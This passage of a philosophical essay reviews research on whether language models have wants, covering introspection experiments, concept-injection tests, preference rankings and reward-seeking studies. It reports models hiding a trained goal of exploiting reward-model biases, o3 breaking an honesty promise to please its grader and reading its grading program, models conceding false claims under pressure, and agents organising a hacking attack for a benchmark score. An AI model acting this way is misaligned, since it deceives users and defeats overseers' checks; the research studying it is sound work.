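One way to find out what motivates a language model is to ask it. It may answer that it wants to help, that it would like a change of topic, or that it has no wants at all. Fluent answers prove little, as Ruth's talk about the kitchen light showed, because they may not depend on the real cause. Her friend can't easily check whether Ruth's answers do, but researchers can check a model's answers by changing the cause and seeing whether the answers change.

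### Choosing for Macbeth

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with choices much like those in Morris and colleagues' study of rental homes. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, choose for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing a flat, and Thor a refrigerator. The options differed on five features, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They used these weights to work out which option each character would pick, then trained the models on 50 such choices per character without including the weights in the training text.

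The models learned the preferences well. When they chose between new options, the weights that best explained their choices correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then asked the models, in conversations that contained no earlier choices, how heavily they were weighing each feature. The table shows how closely these reports matched the weights the trained models were using.

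| Correlation of reports with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

Common sense can't explain the results in the second row, because the weights were random and the original models could not guess them. The models also weren't inferring the weights from their own choices, since they weren't shown any. So the training that changed how they chose also changed how they described their choices. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training on the choices may instead have disposed the models to make matching reports as a side effect.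 The models were also speaking for Macbeth, so their reports don't necessarily show that they know their own desires, just as a novelist can say what her character would pay extra for without learning anything about her own.

Practice at reporting also helped with 100 new characters, whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful for questioning models about preferences they already have, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean has to rely on its general beliefs about what such a man would like, and it could use the same beliefs to guess the weights.

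Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' figures are similar to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, and suggest that models and people are about equally accurate. But the figures don't show which is more accurate, because they were calculated differently and under different conditions. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person over nine features and averaged the results, whereas each model's figure is a single correlation over about 500 weights from 100 characters. People also had no practice at reporting but could remember the choices they had just made, while the models had no choices to look back on, and those that reached 0.75 had been trained on correct reports.

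The range of the weights also affects the correlation. Suppose a model can identify only whether Macbeth likes or dislikes each feature, and reports 100 for every like and −100 for every dislike. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, its reports will correlate with them at about 0.87, even though the reports don't distinguish strong likes and dislikes from weak ones. If it gets the direction wrong about one time in five, the correlation will still be about 0.5. Ruth's reports also had a correlation of 0.5 in the example with size, light and quiet, but she knew that she liked all three and was wrong about which mattered most.

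### Told that it chose the other answer

Wu, who secretly swapped people's preferred AI answers, also tried a version of the experiment on fifteen language models. Each model said which answer was better, and why, for 200 pairs of answers. Wu then told it that it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to explain what made that answer stronger. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false choice at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time.

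When a model accepted a false claim about which answer it had chosen, it could sound much like a person defending a photograph they hadn't picked. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose the second of two answers and called the first "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred the first, it agreed and praised that answer as focused and clear. This happened in only one of 100 trials.

Wu then had the models first reply with only a letter and no reasons. This made four of the fifteen significantly more likely to accept the false choice, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still objected almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the false statement against the reasons they had written, while others checked it against their original answers.

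These results are weak evidence about whether models know their own preferences, because a language model works from the whole conversation each time it replies and can reread its first answer. Suppose Ruth has an email open in which she wrote "I prefer the canal kitchen", and the agent writes back, "Great, so you preferred the one with the tiles." She can correct him just by reading her email. The people in Johansson's experiments had no such record, and the card in their hand showed the wrong face. The models' original answers stayed in the conversation unchanged, followed by a false statement about what they had chosen.

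Even DeepSeek-R1's 51.7 per cent doesn't show that it had forgotten its choice, since the letter was still in the conversation. It may have taken the user's remark as a correction, or gone along with it, as a person may give in to a pushy friend while still knowing what she preferred. Models do give way easily. In another condition, Wu correctly stated each model's choice but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested properly this way, the median model switched 91.4 per cent of the time.

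### Explanations that fit people better than machines

Researchers can see some of what happens inside a language model, whereas Ruth's friend cannot see what was happening in her brain when she chose the flat. What the researchers see sometimes contradicts the model's own account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total while another works out the last digit exactly, and the model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model says it carried the 1, as children learn to do at school.

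Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices. It also counts as confabulation, if one is willing to call a model's statement sincere.

Some of the same model's other explanations were accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote down matched the steps researchers found inside it. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but researchers found no sign that it had run one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. A reader who saw only the written steps could not have told which explanations to believe.

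In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini said it had jotted down phrases, pictured a family of elephants on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, and they conclude that it was copying the way human writers talk about their work. They propose that a model introspects only if its report is accurate and the inner state it describes helped to cause the report.

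They think a second example passes. A language model has a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words. At a low temperature, Gemini looked over its replies, found them consistent and unadventurous, and correctly estimated that the setting was low. (At a high temperature, it denied having a temperature setting.) The setting had affected the text, which had affected the estimate, so the setting and the estimate were causally linked.

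But anyone else could have read the same text and made the same estimate. Gemini was doing what Ruth does when she infers from her browsing that she wants the flat, and that isn't introspection. Zakharova makes a similar objection in *Missing the Subject*, that this kind of evidence could just as well support a judgement about another system. She also argues that language models cannot introspect at all because no self persists through a conversation. This argument is harder to assess because philosophers disagree about what a persisting self requires, but the temperature example fails whether or not she is right.

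Models are also poor at judging how much a particular fact has influenced them. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including these details shifted the smaller model's log-odds of answering "yes" by an average of 1.34, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 79 per cent. When they gave this model, Qwen2.5-7B, the details but asked it to answer as it would have without knowing them, its answers differed by 5.46 from those it gave when it really didn't know. For GPT-4.1, the gap grew from 3.85 to 9.24.

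People are also bad at setting aside what they know. Ruth can't forget the gloomy basement to find out whether she would still have loved the canal flat. But a model can send the question, with the fact left out, to a fresh copy of itself, and Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool for doing so. When instructed to ignore the information or imagine not having it, the models used the tool in at most about a third of cases. Researchers can check a reported reason in the same way. If a model says that it recommended a flat for the light, they can delete the light from the description and see whether the recommendation changes.

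### Planted thoughts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's models can detect concepts planted in their activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. If the list for bread were 3, 1, 4 and the average were 1, 1, 2, the difference would be 2, 0, 2, and he would treat that as the model's representation of bread. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that someone might have planted a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

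The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective strength and place in the network. In 100 trials with no planted concept, it never claimed to detect one. It had to report the intrusion before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. In one failed trial, with "ocean" planted, it replied that it detected nothing and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, it added details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey thinks it may have made up.

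Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to choice blindness than Wu's is. He asked the model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote the answer for it, choosing an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. Most people who received the wrong photograph did not object, so on this simple comparison the model did better. Lindsey then planted the concept of bread in the model's activations for the original sentence, before the forced answer. The model then more often said it had meant to say "bread", and invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread. Planting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did planting "bread" after the answer.

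Lindsey's result is good evidence that the model's claim about its intention depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not just on the text. The experiment differs from the card trick in an important way, because Johansson changed what people received but left their original choice alone, whereas Lindsey also changed the model's record of what it had been about to say. A person with an artificial memory of intending to say "bread" would probably also claim to have intended it. The model still confabulated its reason for thinking of bread.

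Several studies have since tried to find out what models are detecting. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that apparent detection in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was only a general bias towards "yes". Planting a concept made the model more likely to say "yes" when asked whether it detected one, but the increase was just as large for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey had checked for this effect in Opus 4.1 and had not found it. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found that a general bias towards "yes" could not fully explain detection in larger models. They traced detection to groups of internal features that respond to a disturbance and switch off others that would otherwise make the model answer "no".

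Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can tell that something odd has happened without being able to identify the concept planted in their activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models even know that the oddity is inside them. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed a model towards a concept. Four models often reported planted thoughts in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two cases apart.

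*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is introspection, provided that the report depends on the change through an internal route and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Both sides have a point. A model that says "something is unusual" may be reporting a real internal change, while its further claim that someone has planted a thought is a guess. But a concept such as bread is not a motive. To report what it wants, a model would have to identify a state that steers its behaviour and say what that state aims at, which none of these experiments required it to do.

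### Where a model gets the word "want"

A language model learns the word "want" from text in which other people say what they want, whereas children learn to say it while they are hungry, tired or reaching for a toy. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that learning from such text gives a model little reason to connect the word "I" with itself. If you had to predict how a stranger's message continues after "When I try to examine my visual perception, I", you would think about what people tend to write in such messages, and your own perception would matter only because you are also human. A model spends most of its training on tasks like this, and looking at its own activations would rarely help.

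According to the essay, later training could reward some self-monitoring, but the case for this is weak. Macar and colleagues did find that later training makes a difference. Before it, Google's Gemma 3 model reported detecting a planted thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. It could tell the difference only after training that contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one, the same kind of comparison developers use to build reward models.

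Later training also teaches models which descriptions of themselves developers approve of. Macar and colleagues suspected that as models learn to refuse requests, they also learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this hides some of what they can detect. When they removed the part of Gemma's activations most closely tied to refusing, it detected planted thoughts in 63.8 per cent of trials, up from 10.8 per cent. False alarms also rose, from none to 7.3 per cent, but the model's greater readiness to say yes accounts for only a small part of the increase in detection. Training models on answers that affirmed having thoughts and internal states also improved detection.

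If developers have trained a model to say that it has no desires, that statement is hardly evidence that it has none. The same goes for a model that has learned to say it loves helping people. A model may also have learned to keep quiet about its motives. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's activations.

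Some statements about wanting may still reflect something real in the model. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* describes two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in conversation. One wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to "pivot" because the discussion was running out of material, and then changed the subject. The essay suggests that training on programming tasks, where repeating a failed approach is a mistake, may have given the model something like a taste for variety. This is possible, but the model could also have changed the subject because it had just written that it wanted to. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, and characters who say they want to do something usually go on to do it.

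### The parity argument

The essay also remarks that people can be right that they wanted something while inventing the reasons why, and that models may be the same. This is a mild version of the parity argument, which says that we should not dismiss AI self-reports for faults that human self-reports share. Its premises are roughly these:

1. People often misdescribe their own motives without noticing.
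2. We do not conclude from this that people have no motives, or ignore what they say about them.
3. AI systems' descriptions of their motives have similar faults.
4. If a fault does not discredit one speaker's reports, it should not discredit another's.
5. So these faults are not a reason to dismiss what AI systems say they want.

In May 2026 Jessica Hullman objected to a version of this argument that she had heard people use to defend applying words like "desire" to AI. She calls it "bad logic" because it treats people's reports and machines' reports, which look alike on the surface, as indistinguishable on the grounds that both are imperfect, when we have no solid reason to think that similar processes produce them.

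Her objection is mainly a problem for premise 4. People trust Ruth partly because her error rate is tolerable, but also because they know that she is human, that other people who talk this way usually go on to sign the lease, and that she learned the word "want" in much the same circumstances as they did. The same fault can undermine a speaker's reports more when we know none of this about the speaker.

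Suppose Ruth would say "I want it" 90 per cent of the time if she wanted the flat and 10 per cent of the time if she didn't. If her friend starts out thinking the chances are even, hearing her say it should raise his estimate to 90 per cent. Suppose also that a model has read so many people saying "I want to help" that it would say so 90 per cent of the time if it wanted to help and 80 per cent of the time if it didn't. Hearing it say so should raise an even chance only to about 53 per cent (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.8). Nobody knows the real figures for any model, but they matter more than whether its mistakes resemble human ones. Training leads a model to say such things for reasons unrelated to whether they are true.

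How well the argument holds up depends on what its defenders want to conclude. The weak form, that faulty reports do not prove there is nothing to report, is correct. For example, the model that added 36 and 59 got the right answer but was wrong about how it had done so. Similarly, a model could have a want and describe it falsely. The weak form is a fair reply to the argument that because models confabulate, they can't want anything, but it gives no reason to think that they do want anything.

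Making the same mistakes about themselves would not show that people and AI systems probably have the same kind of mind, so the strong form of the argument fails. When two students make the same odd mistakes in an exam, the teacher suspects that one copied from the other, not that they understand the subject equally well. Language models learned to explain themselves from human explanations, so we should expect their explanations to go wrong in human ways whatever is happening inside them. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people also take many of their explanations from a common stock, so people and models may really be alike in how they explain themselves. But that would not show that similar wants lie behind their explanations.

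Hullman's other objection is that words like "desire" get their meaning from inner experience. Her example is people who choose a job or a place to live out of habit, even though it isn't what they feel they want. In a reply to a reader, she says she isn't asking people to stop using such words for machines if they find them helpful. She calls her post a philosophical commentary more than a call to action.

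This argument does not show that machines have no wants, because a word that people learned through a feeling might still apply to something that lacks the feeling, and wanting in the broad sense does not require it. The argument is more serious as a reason to doubt what machines say about their wants. Ruth learned to use "want" for a state that she was often in at the time, and other people corrected her when she got it wrong. If a language model has states that steer it towards things, nothing in its training on other people's text ensured that its word "want" refers to them. Developers might be able to make that connection by training a model on correct reports, as Plunkett and colleagues did with Macbeth's preferences. But those researchers knew which reports were correct because they had chosen the weights themselves. To train a model to report a want it already had, developers would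 first have to identify that want without relying on what the model says.

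## Whether AI systems' stated preferences move them to act

If what a model says is poor evidence of what it wants, researchers can look at what it does. Similarly, if Ruth says she wants the canal flat but never rings the agent, her friend will begin to doubt that she wants it. Step 4 of the exceptionalist argument, that only learned prediction drives an AI system, would be harder to believe of a system that worked to get what it says it prefers.

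### Consistent rankings

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this with seven newer models. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved, such as those of 60 giant pandas, one cockroach or 1,000 people of a particular religion. They then tested whether the rankings affected the models' work.

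Zhou and Ackerman turned the choices into scores with a method named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that each outcome's appeal varies around an average, and that the chooser takes whichever outcome appeals more at the time. Suppose three outcomes have average appeals of 1.5, 1 and −1, and each varies with a standard deviation of 1. The chooser would take the first over the second about 64 per cent of the time, and the first over the third about 96 per cent. A computer can work backwards from thousands of choices to the averages that fit them best. With these scores, they could predict 94 per cent of the choices they had left out of the calculation.

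Some of the rankings are probably not what any developer intended. Ackerman's essay about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan African countries well above people from Western Europe. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored saving one AI slightly below saving one cockroach.

We would expect choices this orderly from something with wants, but they could have other causes. Ruth could rank a hundred charities consistently and never give money to any of them.

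### Pandas as a prize

Zhou and Ackerman entered the models in imaginary writing competitions. One prompt asked for a short essay on the claim that cities should add bike lanes at the expense of street parking, and promised that if the essay won, a sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas. A second prompt set the same task but offered a different prize. One prize came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. The other tasks were abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three language models judged the two pieces by majority vote, without being shown the prizes.

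If the models wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, they should have written better when one of those outcomes was the prize. The table shows how often the first version in each row beat the second, with ties left out.

| Versions compared | First version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured prize, disfavoured prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Favoured prize, a standard charitable prize | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
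| Instruction to try harder, no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize, no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a favoured prize made no reliable difference for any model on any task. A plain instruction to try harder improved the work in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations. The instruction also lengthened the essays by about 17 words, whereas a favoured prize added a third of a word. So the models were able to write better, and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

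The favoured side won no more reliably when the gap between the two scores was larger, which suggests that the problem wasn't simply that the prizes were too similar in appeal. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better writing than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help either.

There could still be a small effect. The confidence interval for the main result reaches 53.6 per cent, and more than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie, so the judges may have missed slight differences. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other tasks, including programming problems, where the models solved 57.7 per cent with a favoured prize, 59.5 per cent with a disfavoured one and 57.3 per cent with none. Even the strongest encouragement they could devise did not raise scores on such problems, apparently because the models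 were already doing their best, so these results add little evidence.

### Doubts about the competition

A reader of Ackerman's essay suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replies that the harmful prizes, such as funding for bioweapons research, appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. Ackerman adds that when the models reasoned before writing, they rarely showed suspicion and more often seemed to believe the prize was real.

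The second reply is stronger, though a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its answer. The problem with the first is that developers train models to avoid bioweapons, so the word alone might have made the essay worse, whether or not the model believed that anyone would get the money. A reversed prize would help separate these explanations. If the sponsor promised to fund the bioweapons only if the essay lost, a model that cared about the outcome should write better than usual, while one that was only reacting to the word should still write worse.

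Ackerman also ran no human comparison, which he says was beyond the project's budget. This matters because he contrasts the models with people, who he says put more effort into getting what they value more. People often do, but they may not on this task. If Ruth's employer promised to save some pandas in return for the best quarterly report, she might be pleased about the pandas and still write the same report as ever. People given these prompts might also have produced a result close to 50 per cent.

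Finally, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost. The seven models they tested included GPT-5.4 mini and the small Qwen3.5 9B. They acknowledge that stronger models, or models in other settings, might behave differently.

Ackerman concludes that we should assume these models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do. He also thinks their more disturbing preferences are probably not a safety concern. The second conclusion goes too far, because choosing is also a way of acting. Ruth might take the canal flat if offered a choice of all six, but refuse to work a single weekend to afford it. Her preference would still decide where she lived. Similarly, a model that never tries harder for a favoured nationality could still favour it when asked to divide up aid. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models'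 preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

The competitions are therefore evidence against one kind of wanting, in which a model tries harder to get an outcome it prefers. They leave open whether a model's preferences affect what it does when it only has to choose.

### Tasks that models say they like

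Three months earlier, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models tended to give high scores to programming tasks and low ones to tedious tasks such as counting from one to a billion. When asked again, they gave similar scores.

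The models' motivation scores predicted which tasks they chose. In separate sessions, the researchers offered a model two tasks and told it to pick one and do it. When a model picked the same task both times they asked, its earlier motivation score for that task was on average 12 points higher than for the other. But the researchers stopped each model as soon as it had announced and explained its choice, so the behaviour they recorded was another statement. They studied the models doing the tasks in other sessions.

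Models also did better work on tasks to which they gave higher motivation scores. A language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated with the motivation scores at 0.33 when the models gave the scores before starting and at 0.41 when they gave them afterwards, so the scores accounted for roughly 11 and 17 per cent of the variation in quality. The later correlation may have been stronger because each model could see its finished answer and was partly rating the quality of that answer.

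When another reader raised this paper, Ackerman replied that a model's stated liking for a task is arguably a prediction of how well it will do the task. Nahum and colleagues' results give this some support. When they asked the models to break down their motivation, the answers fell into two groups, one about interest, challenge and value, and the other about mastery and fear. The second group, which concerns ability more than liking, correlated with overall motivation at 0.80. Some of the tasks were also impossible for a language model. If a model's stated motivation to count to a billion is low and it then fails to do so, the low motivation need not have caused the failure.

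The correlation could arise even if motivation had no effect on the quality of the answers. Suppose a model scores its motivation at 90 for explaining a program and 10 for counting to a billion, and the judge gives its answers 6 and 2 out of 7. Motivation and quality rise together across the two tasks, but the model might have explained the program just as well if its motivation score had been 50.

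The reply is less convincing about choice. If a model picks the tasks it expects to do well, its forecast is steering what it chooses. Herd thinks that human wanting consists largely of forecasts that steer people in this way, though he means forecasts of reward. So "it is only a forecast" does not show that the model lacks a want unless one already accepts step 3, that wanting is something other than prediction. (The model might also be saying which task sounds more appealing in the text it learned from. It reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people would expect of a human but not of an AI system.)

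The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nahum and colleagues put a sentence before the task, such as a promise of $1,000 for completing it. These sentences raised the models' reported motivation but did not consistently improve their work, and neither did the favoured prizes. Models did worse when told that their effort would make no difference, so there was "no point in trying hard", but that is close to telling them not to try. One result that fits less well is that, in four of the five models, a threat to take money away increased effort and quality more than a promise of money did, so stated consequences can sometimes affect a model's work.

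Researchers could test whether stated motivation does anything beyond predicting success by asking a model both how much it wants to do a task and how well it expects to do. If stated desire still predicted quality among tasks with the same expected result, that would count against Ackerman's explanation. Researchers could also offer a favourite task as a prize. A model that really wanted to explain programs might write a better essay if winning earned it a program to explain and losing meant counting to a billion.

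### Shaped by reward without predicting it

It is tempting to conclude that a model trained by reinforcement learning expects reward, or wants it, but neither follows.

In one common training method, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same request. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a short answer scores 1 and a long one scores 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1, and training makes short answers more likely. Scores of 10 and 9 would also have been adjusted to +1 and −1, and would have changed the model in the same way. No one could then tell from the trained model whether a short answer had earned 1 or 10. The model resembles the actor in Hayden and Niv's example, which always took one of the best options without storing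 what any of them was worth.

Other methods do train a critic to predict reward, but its purpose is to help with training, and the finished model can answer users without it.

So reward can shape a policy, meaning a system's way of choosing what to do, even if no reward predictor is running when the system acts. This counts against reading step 4 as a claim about learned reward prediction. It also counts against the simpler claim that a model only predicts text, because after reinforcement learning, a 95 per cent probability of a short answer reflects what scored well rather than how often people write short answers.

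A system trained by reward may not want the reward either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that learned to play a video game in which it earned reward by collecting a coin. The program learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin, which worked during training because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

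A language model could still develop an internal sense of what will score well if that helped it during training. Højmark and colleagues describe evidence from Anthropic of something like this. A monitor that reads activations found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of a sample of training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 had different internal patterns for tasks that were easier to cheat on than for tasks that were harder. When researchers pushed its activations away from the pattern for a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

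That is good evidence of an internal state that concerns how the model's work will be judged and affects what the model does. It is not enough to show a learned reward prediction in the strict sense. For that, researchers would need to find a signal that rises and falls with the amount of reward the model can expect, as the dopamine response to a cue does in animals, and show that the model uses the signal when it chooses.

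### Breaking a promise to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that tries to help the user will act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put pleasing the grader in conflict with helping the user.

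The researchers made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents that implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking its promise to be honest.

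| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The belief raised the rate at which the model broke its promise by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 later, multiplying the odds by about 2 and about 68. The models' tendency to side with the grader against users and leadership also grew, on average, in 14 programming tests on harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

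The method worked only if the two sets of beliefs conflicted. In early trials, the researchers taught models only what one party preferred, and the models inferred that the other parties preferred it too. As a further check, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

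The later version of o3 kept or broke its promise largely according to which it believed the grader would reward. This is much closer to wanting than a ranking of pandas and cockroaches is, and the most widely held theory of desire counts such a disposition as wanting. The test involved no further training by reward, so the model was acting on a disposition it had acquired earlier.

A sceptic could say that the model had only learned the rule "do what the grader prefers" and followed it without caring about the result, as a clerk follows office policy. Some other evidence fits that explanation less well. During training, certain versions of o3 often looked for the program that would grade them and read it, which is a way of finding out how to get approval, although a well-trained clerk might also look up the policy. Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know whether such a model treats approval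 as an end in itself or as a means to something else, since it would behave the same way in their tests in either case.

The result also comes from versions of one model that had received no safety training, and mostly from programming tasks. The researchers can't rule out that some other feature of their documents favoured the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. He or she did not find the effect. Either the original result depends on something about o3 or its training, or the smaller project missed the effect. The evidence does not yet show that training by reward generally makes models want reward.

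### How a habit spreads during training

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes an AI model more likely to become a reward-seeker. Suppose developers train a model on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind earns reward only on that kind, but working out what the grader rewards and doing it could earn reward on all 100. The argument might help explain why one model became a reward-seeker and another did not, though nobody has shown that it accounts for the difference between o3 and Olmo.

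Training can also make a habit more common without rewarding the habit itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, the change is the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose two of a model's four answers are enthusiastic and score 0.8 and 0.6, while the two plain ones score 0.6 and 0.4. The average score is 0.6 and the covariance is 0.05, so the change is 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.08. If each answer became more common in proportion to its score, the share of enthusiastic answers would rise from 50 to about 58 per cent, even if enthusiasm itself had no effect on the scores.

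The experiment was a small artificial version of this, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but traits that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and those that tended to accompany poor ones became rarer. Stated preferences could arise in the same way. A model could learn to say that it loves programming because such remarks happened to come with good programs. The remark would then be a by-product of training and might have no influence on how the model works.

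Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, proposes a more general way to measure which pressures make a trait more or less common in training. Such measurements could replace some arguments about what reward should produce. Not all of those arguments point to reward-seeking. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training might favour, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

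### Wanting as persistence

Some people who work on AI safety say that a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition is purely behavioural, so it does not depend on what goes on inside the system or whether the system feels anything. Ruth wants the canal flat in this sense if she raises her offer when the owner rejects the first one, tries a second bank when the first turns her down, and gets a builder in when the survey finds damp.

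One argument is that long tasks require wanting of this kind. Large projects that take weeks run into unforeseen problems, and a system that gave up or switched to something else at each one would rarely finish. A system that reliably finishes long and difficult tasks must therefore want something, in the sense that it keeps returning to some target.

The conclusion is close to being true by definition, so it is hard to deny but may seem to prove little. A satnav reroutes after every wrong turn, yet few people would say it wants to get to Leeds. A defender can answer that this sort of wanting comes in degrees. The satnav can deal with a wrong turn, but it can't arrange other transport if the car breaks down. AI agents can do much more, like the ones in Suleyman's essay that organised a hacking attack in pursuit of a benchmark score.

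We can't tell from the argument what the target will be. The game-playing program earned its reward from the coin, but it steered towards the right-hand side of the screen. Whether language models want things in the behavioural sense also varies from case to case. Zhou and Ackerman's models hardly seem to want pandas saved, since they wouldn't even write a better essay for them. The later version of o3 more plausibly wants its grader's approval, because it changed what it did when its beliefs about how to get that approval changed.

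An exceptionalist could accept all of this and still assert step 4, because a system that runs entirely on learned predictions could keep returning to a target. But the move from step 4 to step 5 becomes harder to justify. If persistent steering is enough for wanting, a system can want things even when learned prediction produces its steering. The exceptionalist can reply that wanting in the human sense takes more than steering, but would then have to say what else it takes without relying on how wanting seems from the inside.

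## Grounds for a difference that do not rest on introspection

An exceptionalist who gives up step 2 can still argue for step 5, that AI systems do not want in the human sense. The usual arguments are that people have living bodies, have feelings, and can endorse or reject their own wants. To support step 5, the exceptionalist has to identify something that wanting requires and AI systems lack. A difference alone is not enough. For example, Ruth has kneecaps and language models do not, but nobody thinks that wanting a flat requires kneecaps.

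### Living bodies

The argument from living bodies goes like this:

1. An agent wants something in the full sense only if the agent itself has something at stake.
2. Only a system that must keep itself in existence has anything at stake.
3. People must keep themselves in existence, and present AI systems do not.
4. So people want things in the full sense, and present AI systems do not.

Di Paolo's case for premise 2 starts with the cell. A cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. As Quanta Magazine explains, these two tasks conflict, because the cell must let in matter and energy to build itself but shut out its surroundings to remain separate. It therefore has to regulate what crosses the membrane according to its present needs. Some things are good for the cell and others bad, although nobody has given it a goal. Di Paolo calls such a system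 precarious, since it will fall apart unless it keeps regulating this exchange successfully.

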